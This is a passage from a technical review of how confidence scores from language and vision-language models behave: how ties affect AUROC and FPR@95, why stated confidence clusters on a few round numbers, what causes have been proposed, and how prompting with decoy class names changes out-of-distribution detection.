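Developers often respond to poor confidence scores by recalibrating them. Platt scaling, for example, replaces a score *s* with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*as* + *b*)), an S-shaped curve whose constants *a* and *b* are fitted to labelled examples. When *a* is positive, the new score always rises with the old one.

Applying a strictly increasing function *g* to the scores cannot change AUROC or FPR@95. Images with the same score *s* get the same new score *g*(*s*), so every tie remains, and an image that scored higher than another still does. AUROC depends only on this order and these ties, so it stays the same. The images that score at least *c* are exactly the ones whose new score is at least *g*(*c*). Every threshold on the old scale therefore has a counterpart on the new one that accepts the same images, so FPR@95 stays the same. *Receiver Operating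 Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this invariance among the attractions of ROC analysis, and it is useful when the aim is to compare scores on different scales.

In the example with 1,000 photographs of each kind, 930 of the 950 with the high score are familiar, and 70 of the 1,050 with the low score are. A developer could replace the high score with 0.979 and the low one with 0.067. These would be perfectly calibrated probabilities that a photograph is familiar on that sample, but FPR@95 would still be 100%.

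Some methods, such as isotonic regression, require only that the new score never falls as the old one rises. Isotonic regression fits a step function to the data, so it can give two neighbouring scores the same new value. This removes a threshold, which can raise FPR@95 but never lower it.

Recalibration can separate tied images only if it uses something besides the score. A developer could fit a separate curve for each class the model names, so that a 95 for "bald eagle" becomes 0.97 and a 95 for "spider web" becomes 0.60. This helps if the model is more reliable on some classes than on others, but two images with the same predicted class and score remain tied.

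### Resolution and discrimination

A score's resolution is the number of distinct values it uses. Resolution is easy to add without improving discrimination.

If we add a random number to each score from the same two-valued detector, too small to move a low score past a high one, nearly every image gets its own score. The expected AUROC is still 0.955, because each former tie is equally likely to be broken either way. But FPR@95 drops from 100% to about 30%, the figure for random tie-breaking, even though the random numbers add no information about the images.

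This makes a drop from 100% hard to interpret. If a new prompt or scoring method cuts FPR@95 from 100% to 30%, adding random noise to the original scores might have cut it as much. For InternVL2-76B on iNaturalist, the figures from the full run imply that noise alone would lower the rate to between 4% and 44%. A fair test of a change compares it with the original scores plus noise, or checks whether AUROC has also risen.

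In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) measured how well several kinds of confidence score identified the mistakes that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, made on four text classification tasks. As a baseline, they also assigned confidence at random. These random scores hardly ever repeated, and their AUROC was 0.482, about chance level. The five most common values of the model's stated confidence covered 92% of answers, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.661. The token probability of the chosen label was as finely spread as the random scores, and its AUROC was 0.623, lower than that of the much coarser stated confidence.

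### Gaps between thresholds, and a ranking that depends on them

Merdjanovska and colleagues also show that low resolution causes problems when a developer uses confidence to withhold doubtful answers. On SST-2, a set of 872 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, from 60 to 98. More than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95.

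Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next possible threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so a developer who wanted 98% had to reject about 140 more answers to gain the last tenth of a point. A finer score, built from the probabilities of the digits in the stated number, reached 98% by rejecting 28.1%.

The usual summary of this trade-off is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. By convention, the accuracy is 100% when the system rejects everything. As with the ROC curve, someone has to decide how to join the points, and Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the decision could reverse the ranking of methods. Their averages over the four tasks for Qwen3-32B were:

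| Method | AUARC, straight lines | Rank | AUARC, steps | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four repeated answers | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence, with a second guess | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Average stated confidence over four answers | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Consistency sampling, which measures agreement among four answers, falls from first place to last. The same happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the comparison covered only four methods because token probabilities were unavailable.

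A constant score shows where the inflation comes from. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always states the same confidence. The system can answer everything, with 80% accuracy, or nothing, which counts as 100% by convention. A straight line between these two points has an area of 0.90 under it, while a step curve has 0.80, the same as random rejection. The line adds 0.10 for intermediate results that no threshold can produce. Consistency sampling has the same problem because four answers to a two-label question can only produce agreement of 50%, 75% or 100%. If the four answers are unanimous for most questions, a long stretch of the curve is a straight line towards an accuracy that the system never reaches.

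Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to recommend steps for AUARC, but they are mistaken in saying that AUROC is stepwise by default. Muschelli, whom they cite for this, found that scikit-learn, SAS, four R packages and one of two Stata commands all gave the straight-line figure of 0.604 in the example above, and only the other Stata command gave 0.364. The scikit-learn result also contradicts their claim that its AUROC function interpolates correctly, unlike the general-purpose function researchers use for AUARC.

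Scikit-learn's documentation is consistent with Muschelli's account. Its general-purpose function, *auc*, uses the trapezoidal rule, which connects the points of a curve with straight lines. In the copy of the code that CausalML hosts, the dedicated AUROC function finds the points of the ROC curve and passes them to *auc*. The out-of-distribution library *detectors* also calls *auc* directly to compute AUROC.

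The mistake doesn't affect the AUARC results, and it doesn't mean published AUROC figures are inflated in the same way. A straight line on a ROC curve gives exactly the average result of breaking ties at random, whereas the final line towards 100% on an accuracy-rejection curve lies above anything random tie-breaking could achieve.

### What to report

A single false positive rate leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a clustered score. The most useful addition is a histogram of the scores, drawn separately for positives and negatives, because it shows whether more than 5% of the positives have the lowest score. A paper should also report the number of distinct values, counted after any softmax or rounding, because those steps can merge values that were distinct in the model's output.

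With so few thresholds, a report can also list every attainable pair of true and false positive rates. For InternVL2-76B on the smaller sample, the iNaturalist list has only one pair, in which the detector accepts 95.06% of the 385 familiar images and 2.20% of the unfamiliar ones. If it had accepted one fewer familiar image, it would have missed the 95% target and the reported false positive rate would have been 100%. With the list, readers can see this and decide whether 95% was the right target.

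Finally, researchers should state the tie rule for each measure and which group counts as positive. For the detector that accepts 93% of familiar images and 2% of unfamiliar ones, the reported false positive rate can range from 2% to 100% depending only on those choices.

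## Why models repeat the same few numbers

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues plotted the confidence scores that four language models gave on school mathematics problems. Most were multiples of five between 80 and 100. People talk about confidence in much the same way, and earlier research had found this habit in the kind of text that models learn from. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggested, without testing the idea, that the models might be imitating it.

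Later models still repeat a few numbers, and researchers have proposed other causes. A model may default to certainty unless something overrides it, its training may reward confident answers, or it may hold a finer signal of confidence that its written scores don't reflect. The cause affects which remedy could work. For example, a different scale might help if a model tends to round its scores, but not if it treats every answer as certain.

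### Favourite numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, counted the numbers that six models gave as confidence scores. The questions were all text only: 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

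| Model | Most common number | Share of answers | Accuracy at that number | Overall accuracy | Share of top three numbers | Distinct numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% | 85.3% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% | 88.6% | 19 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% | 92.1% | 17 |
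| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% | 90.3% | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence score of 100 to more than two thirds of its answers and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% of all its answers. A score of 100 from this model is therefore almost no help in telling whether an answer is right. The other models' most common scores are only slightly more informative, which fits Dai and Wang's view that the most common number works as a default.

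The most common score also differs from model to model, so a score can be better evidence of which model wrote it than of whether the answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different task, judging a writer's age. For five of six models, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers, while average confidence differed widely and reliably between models.

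Some of Dai and Wang's other figures are inconsistent. They report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini's confidence as a predictor of whether its answers were right. But the figures in the table imply that Gemini gave 100 to about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. Nothing can rank above 100, so even if Gemini ordered all its other answers perfectly, the AUROC would be at most 0.57. Using the separate figures for the three question sets raises that limit to 0.64 at most. Qwen3-30B's AUROC of 0.74 is too high for the same reason. Either some of the figures are wrong or Dai and Wang used a method they don't describe. The counts of stated numbers deserve more trust than the measures of how informative those numbers are, because the counts are simpler to produce and agree with Merdjanovska and colleagues' result for Qwen3-32B.

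### Moving the ends of the scale

A model that rates its confidence relative to the ends of a scale should adjust its scores when those ends move. Dai and Wang tested this by raising the lower end to 20, 40 or 60 and telling the model that this number meant no confidence at all. Raising it to 20 made little difference. On the scale from 60 to 100, moderate confidence should be about 80, but the models' scores stayed near the top and clustered even more tightly. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's scores covered about 12 points on the usual scale and only about 3 on this one.

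They also tried scales with irregular endpoints. About a fifth of the whole numbers in each range are multiples of five, so a model with no preference for round numbers would give a multiple of five about 20% of the time.

| Scale | GPT-5.2: multiples of five | GPT-5.2: out of range | Qwen3-30B: multiples of five | Qwen3-30B: out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 94.2% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
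| 0 to 97 | 89.1% | 0.5% | 92.8% | 1.2% |
| 0 to 73 | 76.8% | 1.8% | 82.6% | 5.8% |
| 14 to 86 | 72.1% | 2.4% | 80.1% | 6.5% |
| 3 to 38 | 58.3% | 8.6% | 68.4% | 21.2% |

The preference weakened but never disappeared. On the scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave numbers outside the range in more than a fifth of its replies, not counting numbers that were outside by only a point.

The way a program picks each token may also make a model repeat numbers, but GPT-5.2's preference for multiples of five is present in the token probabilities themselves. Dai and Wang ran their main tests at a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most probable token. A model could then write 95 every time even if 93 and 96 were almost as likely. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so those other numbers should appear often. GPT-5.2 still wrote multiples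 of five 88.1% of the time on MMLU at that setting.

Dai and Wang confirmed this by reading the token probabilities of two open-weight models at the point where the number begins. Multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. Across conditions, these shares correlated with how often the models wrote multiples of five (0.93 and 0.91).

Dai and Wang interpret the correlation as evidence that models prefer numbers that are common in their training text. This evidence is weak because a model picks its numbers from these probabilities, so its choices would match them whatever the cause. They did not count how often each number occurs in training text. Their changes to the scale do show that the preference is largely for particular numbers rather than for positions on the scale.

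### The 0 to 20 scale

Dai and Wang recommend asking for a number from 0 to 20, mainly because that scale scored best on a measure psychologists use for human judgement. The measure is an efficiency ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The value of d′ is how well a person can tell apart the things in a task, such as a faint sound and silence. Meta-d′ is how well the person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, in the same units. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers, and a lower ratio means that some of that information is lost.

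Switching from the usual scale to a 0 to 20 scale raised GPT-5.2's ratio from 0.92 to 0.95. It raised the average over seven models, including an older one added for this test, from 0.76 to 0.82. A 0 to 5 scale did worst, averaging 0.70. The 0 to 20 scale also did better at higher temperatures and with two other prompt wordings, and task accuracy barely changed.

The ratio is hard to interpret, however, because the printed definitions of d′ and meta-d′ differ only in their threshold. For meta-d′, Dai and Wang choose a threshold, find the share *H* of right answers and the share *F* of wrong answers with confidence above it, and calculate

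meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones exceed the threshold, the result is 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37 after rounding. The printed formula for d′ uses the same two shares at another threshold, which they call the model's own decision criterion and don't specify further. In psychology, d′ comes from the person's answers to the task, and confidence plays no part in it. If Dai and Wang calculated the ratio as printed, it compares a model's confidence at one threshold with the same confidence at another, and says nothing about how much of the model's knowledge reaches the number.

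The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between scales. Dai and Wang convert every number to a value between 0 and 1, then apply thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. A 95 on the usual scale of 0 to 100 becomes 0.95 and passes the lower threshold, but a 95 on the scale from 60 to 100 becomes 0.875 and falls below both. GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 on that scale, and some of the drop could come from the conversion.

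Clustered scores can also make calibration error misleading. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the error fell from 0.082 on the usual scale to 0.054 on the 0 to 20 scale when the bins had equal widths. When each bin held the same number of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048, so most of the apparent gain came from how the clustered numbers fell into bins.

The 21 values on the shorter 0 to 20 scale correspond exactly to the multiples of five from 0 to 100, so the scale offers no finer steps than models already use. Any benefit has to come from models spreading their answers over more of those values. GPT-5.2 showed some sign of this on MMLU, where only 61% of its answers on the 0 to 20 scale were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. The change is easy to try, but Dai and Wang did not measure its effect on FPR@95.

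### High confidence alongside scattered probabilities

A high stated confidence would be less puzzling if the model's token probabilities were just as high. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two in five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the probability of the answer letter, then asked the model in a follow-up request to state its confidence.

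Stated confidence and token probabilities differed most on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, where the models answered only 16% to 29% of questions correctly. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, for example, Karmakar and Chatterjee found a calibration error of 0.085 using token probabilities and 0.625 using the stated number. The model spread its probability over several answer letters, roughly as a model that is usually wrong should, but its written confidence was high.

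All five models still showed the gap when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal between 0 and 1. On four easier tests, the gap was usually small or reversed. The worst failures came when accuracy was low and the first token's probability was scattered, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

Token probabilities were not always a reliable alternative to verbal confidence. Gemma-3-4B was badly overconfident on both measures, and its token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.497 on MMLU-Pro. These results cover calibration, not discrimination.

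### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used short logic stories to compare numbers with other ways of expressing doubt. In one story, a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case. The stamp must be in the yellow case if the story rules out the other two, but only might be there if the story rules out just the black one.

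Mazzaccara and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, 300 uncertain stories and 150 certain ones. They used three response formats: completing a sentence in its own words, answering with "I don't know" as an option, and giving a score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). On the uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when completing a sentence, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when giving a score. They counted any score below 5, even a 4, as uncertain.

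The figure for numerical scores may make the model look somewhat worse than it is. The model had to give a score without first writing an answer, and the prompt asked how confident it was about "the answer to the yes/no question". If the model was certain that the story leaves the question open, a 5 would be reasonable.

To find the mechanism, Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, which are added networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. They picked out 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the next word towards "might" or "could". When they suppressed these features in stories that the model had handled correctly, its rate of uncertain wording fell from 99% to 0%. The model still expressed certainty every time when they suppressed the 20 leading certainty features in the certain stories. They conclude that certainty is this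 model's default, which a small group of features has to override.

They then boosted the uncertainty features in the cases that the model had got wrong:

| Way of expressing doubt | Errors before the boost | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 34 | 32 (94%) |
| Abstention | 82 | 30 (37%) |
| Number from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 (0.4%) |

In the numeric errors, the token "5" already held 95% of the probability on average. The boost lowered the expected score slightly but almost never changed the number the model wrote.

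This is a causal test of the default for words, but it is much weaker evidence about numbers, because a model could use other features when it writes a score. Mazzaccara and colleagues chose the features for their effect on words such as "might". They also tested only one small model, with its reasoning mode off.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that raise its confidence score. Two models with 3 billion parameters answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Zhao and colleagues took wrong answers that had received high confidence and replaced each with the correct answer, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They searched using only the cases where this correction made the model less likely to give a high score, so the score was clearly not tracking correctness in those cases.

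Comparing the model's activity before and after the swap showed that the preference for high numbers comes from a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. The components were largely the same across three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, removed 74% to 79% of the preference.

Zhao and colleagues also lowered the model's confidence by adjusting ten components as it wrote the number. On one set of questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama-3.2-3B. This is strong evidence that these components inflate the model's confidence. But the lower calibration error doesn't show that the adjusted numbers separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

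### A finer signal inside the model

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models form a graded estimate of how good an answer is. This counts against another possible explanation for the repeated numbers, that models have no such estimate. The evidence comes mainly from Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, which gave short answers to trivia questions and rated its confidence on a scale of verbal classes such as "almost certain". Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know whether Gemma works out its confidence only when it has to write the rating, or earlier.

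The signal appeared earlier, at the line break straight after the answer. A model of this kind reads text from left to right, so its activity at that point can't depend on a later request for a rating. Several experiments supported this:

- **Steering.** Adding a pattern of activity typical of high or low confidence at the line break raised or lowered the rating. The same change one token later had no effect.
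- **Swapping.** Copying the activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the text stayed the same.
- **Blocking.** When Kumaran and colleagues stopped the model from looking back at the line break as it wrote a rating from 0 to 9, up to 21% of ratings changed. Stopping it from looking back at the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control test.

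They conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it when writing the rating. The main result also held for a second model, for two other sets of questions, and when the rating was a number from 0 to 100. It held less clearly for a reasoning model, where the signal was spread across its reasoning text.

The stored signal is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

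*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on such a signal. Four models were given 1,000 factual questions, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to abstain. Token probability and stated confidence from the first round both helped predict when a model would abstain in the second, and the two together predicted this better than either alone. The models' internal activity also contained information about confidence that neither measure fully captured.

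Steering Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence made it abstain less, and steering it towards low confidence made it abstain more. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering pattern from the difference between questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and questions where it only slightly did. Some of the effect could therefore come from pushing the model directly towards or away from abstaining. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can act on differences in confidence that its written rating only partly expresses. Anyone with access to the model's internal activity could train a small program, called a probe, to detect these differences.

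These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found a mechanism that depends little on whether the answer is correct. The difference may come from the cases they studied. Zhao and colleagues looked at confident mistakes made by two small models, while Kumaran and colleagues used a much larger model that was fairly well calibrated and used both ends of its scale. A model could also have both mechanisms, with a graded signal feeding into components that push most ratings towards the top.

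### Rewards for confident answers

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further in two steps. First, they train it to imitate good example replies. Then they ask people to choose the better reply in each of many pairs, and train the model to produce replies like the ones people chose. The second step often uses a reward model, a separate model that learns from those choices to score new replies.

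Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two pairs of open-weight models before and after preference training. The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings covered much of the scale before this training, but most were near the top afterwards.

Leng and colleagues then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took replies from a standard test set and attached a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two replies differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the one with high confidence higher. This happened even with replies that people had rejected, so a model in training could get more reward by stating high confidence whether or not its answer was good.

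They also tested whether changing the reward model would change confidence, using a version that rewarded high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B trained with this version had a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary preference training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. As a control, they trained models on the same requests for confidence with the original reward model, and calibration was worse. The reward model was therefore a cause of overconfidence in these models, although they were small and are now old.

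Preference training can't be the only cause, because stated confidence is already poorly calibrated before any of this later training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models with their base versions, which had learned only to continue text. Each model gave a percentage for every option in four-way multiple-choice questions. The calibration error ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 for the base versions and from 0.41 to 0.71 for the fully trained models. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that gives every option a high percentage has a large calibration error.

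The finished models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Their stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when an answer appeared in the model's part of the conversation than when the same answer appeared in the user's.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, suggest why reinforcement learning (training by reward) and preference training might make a model's confidence less reliable. Training on example replies teaches a model to match how often each answer occurs. Training by reward shifts probability towards whichever reply gets more reward, and after many rounds a small advantage can leave one reply with nearly all the probability. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) adds that rewarding only correct answers can encourage guessing.

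Xie and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. Training on examples reduced its average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The other two methods, which used rewards or preferences, made its confidence less reliable. The researchers measured token probabilities, not written numbers, but a model also uses token probabilities to choose which number to write. The same process could therefore make a model that slightly favors 95 over 90 write 95 almost every time.

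### From high numbers to few numbers

Most of the causal tests concern how high a model's confidence is, not how many different numbers it uses. The best experimental evidence on clustering comes from Dai and Wang's changes to the scale, which support the view that models have a strong tendency to report round numbers. The origin of this tendency is still speculative. A direct test would change how often certain numbers appear in the training text and then check which ones the model reports most often. Leng and colleagues' comparison suggests that preference training narrows the range of numbers, but they compared finished models and did not run a controlled experiment that counted distinct values.

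The evidence for a graded internal signal is stronger, since Kumaran and colleagues changed the signal in several ways and the rating changed with it. The evidence for certainty as a default is convincing for words in one small model, but the idea is mostly untested for numbers. These explanations are compatible. Most likely, a model forms a graded assessment of its answer, training pushes most ratings towards the top of the scale, and the model's habit of using certain numbers then reduces them to a few values. No experiment has traced all these steps in one model.

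The experiments on scales, internal signals and training all used text. For images, Kim and colleagues offer only a conjecture. Multimodal models learn largely from images paired with matching captions, so their training may include few images that fit none of the available descriptions. This could bias them towards the classes listed in the prompt. Kim and colleagues also suggest that training on human preferences may have made models less likely to go beyond the options they are given.

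InternVL2-26B's results fit the conjecture, but LLaVA-v1.6's tendency to reject familiar images does not. Kim and colleagues did not test it by training a model with mismatched pairs. Even if the conjecture is right, the bias would explain why a model picks a listed class for an unfamiliar image, but not why it gives that class a confidence score of 99.99 instead of 70.

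## Asking the question differently

A developer who can see only a model's written reply can still change the request. Some changes affect only the scale, such as Dai and Wang's use of a scale from 0 to 20. Others change what the model has to judge, by adding names to the list, asking about the image before the answer, or asking the model to compare answers instead of rating them. Random noise also adds resolution, so a rise in AUROC is a better sign than added resolution that the new scores contain new information.

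### Adding decoys to the list

Kim and colleagues suspected that models force unfamiliar images into the listed classes because they rarely go beyond the options in a prompt. Their remedy, Reflexive Guidance, has the model write extra options for each image. It takes two requests:

1. The model sees the image and suggests 40 class names, 20 for things that look similar and 20 for things that look different or belong to another domain. A program removes duplicates and any name spelled exactly like a listed class.
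2. The model classifies the image as before, but the suggestions now join the 200 listed classes and "none of these classes". It gives every option a confidence score.

The suggestions act as decoys. With the plain prompt, InternVL2-26B classified a softball picture as "baseball player" and a dotted pattern as "scarf". With decoys, it chose "softball player" and "polka dot", neither of which is a listed class. The detection score is still the largest softmax value among the 200 listed classes, so when the model confidently chooses a decoy, the score drops to nearly zero.

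Kim and colleagues tested three models on the smaller sample of 4,170 images. FPR@90 in the table is the false positive rate when the detector has to accept only 90% of familiar images. All figures are percentages.

| Model and prompt | Usable replies | Accuracy on familiar images | AUROC | FPR@90 | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B, plain | 61.0 | 91.2 | 63.11 | 73.12 | 73.12 |
| InternVL2-26B, decoys | 86.1 | 93.5 | 93.19 | 10.24 | 10.27 |
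| InternVL2-76B, plain | 97.3 | 89.1 | 75.30 | 44.46 | 44.46 |
| InternVL2-76B, decoys | 95.8 | 90.9 | 90.60 | 8.92 | 64.36 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 87.6 | 90.6 | 89.85 | 15.62 | 19.34 |
| GPT-4o, decoys | 79.6 | 91.6 | 94.61 | 4.02 | 25.66 |

AUROC rose for all three models, most on lookalikes. On SSB-Hard, InternVL2-26B rose from 52.51%, barely better than chance, to 90.41%. The rows cover different sets of usable replies, but the pattern was the same on the 1,430 images for which every model gave a usable reply.

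The decoys have to come from the image. When GPT-4o wrote them from the list of classes alone, every image got the same decoys, and InternVL2-26B's AUROC reached only 65.88%.

### A better ranking with a worse false positive rate

FPR@95 got worse for the two stronger models, and for InternVL2-76B it rose by 20 points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a few familiar images with ambiguous or inaccurate labels. One photograph labelled "bee" mostly shows a cactus-like plant. Another, labelled "grand piano", shows the piano's mechanism, and GPT-4o suggested "grand piano mechanism" as a decoy. A model with good vision suggests a more accurate name than the official label and chooses it with high confidence, so the familiar image gets the score of an unfamiliar one.

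A few such images are enough to make the detector miss the 95% target. With decoys, InternVL2-76B gave usable replies to 375 familiar images. The detector must accept 357 of them to reach 95%, so it can reject at most 18. The model named 341 correctly but missed the target, so it must have put between 19 and 34 familiar images outside the listed classes. With the plain prompt, 19 of 385 were rejected, which just met the target, but 19 rejections out of 375 would have missed it.

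The 90% target requires 338 images, and the 341 correct answers are enough to meet it. The FPR@90 of 8.92% is the share of unfamiliar images that the model put in a listed class (323 of 3,620).

The explanation therefore fits the numbers, but Kim and colleagues illustrate it with examples and don't count how many of the lost images have bad labels. They also say that the higher FPR@95 is not a negative effect of their method, which is too generous because the labels were just as bad before the decoys were added. A working system will also receive photographs in which the listed object is small or partly hidden, and near-synonyms of a listed class can stay among the decoys. For example, GPT-4o gave the decoy "kayaking gear" a score of 100 for a photograph labelled "canoe".

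If InternVL2-76B had used only two scores, its FPR@95 would have been 100%, so some of its lowest scores must have differed, probably by the tiny amounts that remain after the softmax. These differences didn't help detection, since breaking the ties at random would have given an expected FPR@95 of at most about 52%.

Reflexive Guidance mainly changes which class scores highest. InternVL2-26B gained some scores between the extremes, but GPT-4o's scores became even more extreme. The method helps separate familiar from unfamiliar images but makes the scores little or no finer-grained, so a developer who uses it should check how many familiar images are assigned to decoy classes before choosing a target.

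It requires two calls per image. Kim and colleagues estimate that this adds only about 14% to the computation for the InternVL2 models, because the first request is short and the program can store the processed image between calls. They did not store it for GPT-4o, and their bill rose by 47%, from $73 to $107.

### Decoy names from one model, scores from another

MM-OOD, the method in *Vision Also You Need*, also prompts a multimodal model for decoy names, but never for its confidence. The score comes from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. *NegRefine* (2025) explains that CLIP converts an image and a phrase such as "This is a dog" into points in the same space, so a program can measure how close they are.

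MM-OOD finds decoys that resemble the listed classes by showing the multimodal model a typical photograph of each class and asking for lookalikes. These photographs worked poorly for finding more distant decoys, because the model's suggestions stayed too close to them. For distant decoys, the model first suggests a name from text alone, an image generator draws it, and the model uses the drawing to suggest another name.

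CLIP then compares each test image with all the listed names and decoys. The program applies a softmax to the similarities, takes the largest value for a listed name, and subtracts a quarter of the largest value for a decoy. The similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax doesn't push them to extremes as it does with scores from 0 to 100. The resulting scores are practically continuous.

With ten familiar classes and 20 similar unfamiliar ones, MM-OOD had an FPR@95 of 3.84%, compared with 7.01% for an earlier method with text-only decoys and 5.72% for a CLIP score without decoys. With 1,000 familiar classes, however, MM-OOD's rate was between 57% and 60%, at most about one point better than the earlier method. A high-resolution score can therefore still discriminate poorly. Decoys also don't always improve discrimination. When the familiar images were pet breeds, a simple CLIP score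 without decoys had an average rate of 0.20%, compared with 0.40% for MM-OOD at its better setting.

The multimodal model is used only once for each list of classes, so each new image needs only a CLIP comparison. The drawback is that detection then depends on how well CLIP recognizes images. In Kim and colleagues' main test, OpenCLIP had an AUROC of 83.54%, below GPT-4o's but above InternVL2-76B's.

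### Asking about the image first

A model may misread an image and then reason confidently from the mistake. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether multimodal models account for this risk when they state their confidence. They compared three groups: models trained to follow instructions, models that reason in text, and two OpenAI models (o3 and o4-mini) that use images in their reasoning.

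The questions came from five benchmarks. MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects, VideoMMMU uses educational videos, Visual SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and MathVista and MathVision test mathematics with diagrams. Each model reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

The table shows seven of the ten models in the main comparison. Its last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error on MathVision. This sum equals a model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on that average.

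| Model | Reasoning | MMMU-Pro: accuracy / ECE | MathVision: accuracy / ECE | Average confidence on MathVision, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | with images | 73.7% / 0.047 | 56.0% / 0.111 | 67.1% |
| o4-mini | with images | 68.7% / 0.174 | 52.4% / 0.327 | 85.1% |
| o1 | in text | 70.4% / 0.245 | 51.0% / 0.447 | 95.7% |
| Skywork-R1V2-38B | in text | 55.2% / 0.312 | 39.6% / 0.427 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | instruction model | 65.0% / 0.321 | 43.0% / 0.535 | 96.5% |
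| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | instruction model | 53.8% / 0.392 | 40.8% / 0.580 | 98.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | instruction model | 55.1% / 0.387 | 34.2% / 0.617 | 95.9% |

Higher accuracy explains only a little of o3's advantage. On MathVision, o3 was five points more accurate than o1, but its calibration error was a quarter as large because it stated much lower confidence. The instruction models were wrong more often than right on this test, but their average confidence was probably still above 95%, which left little room for scores to spread out.

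Xuan and colleagues also gave models the same problems as images and as text, using the IsoBench benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a calibration error of 0.431 with images and 0.200 with text, while o3 had a lower error with images (0.037) than with text (0.081). When the whole question appeared inside the image, calibration got worse even for o3 and o4-mini.

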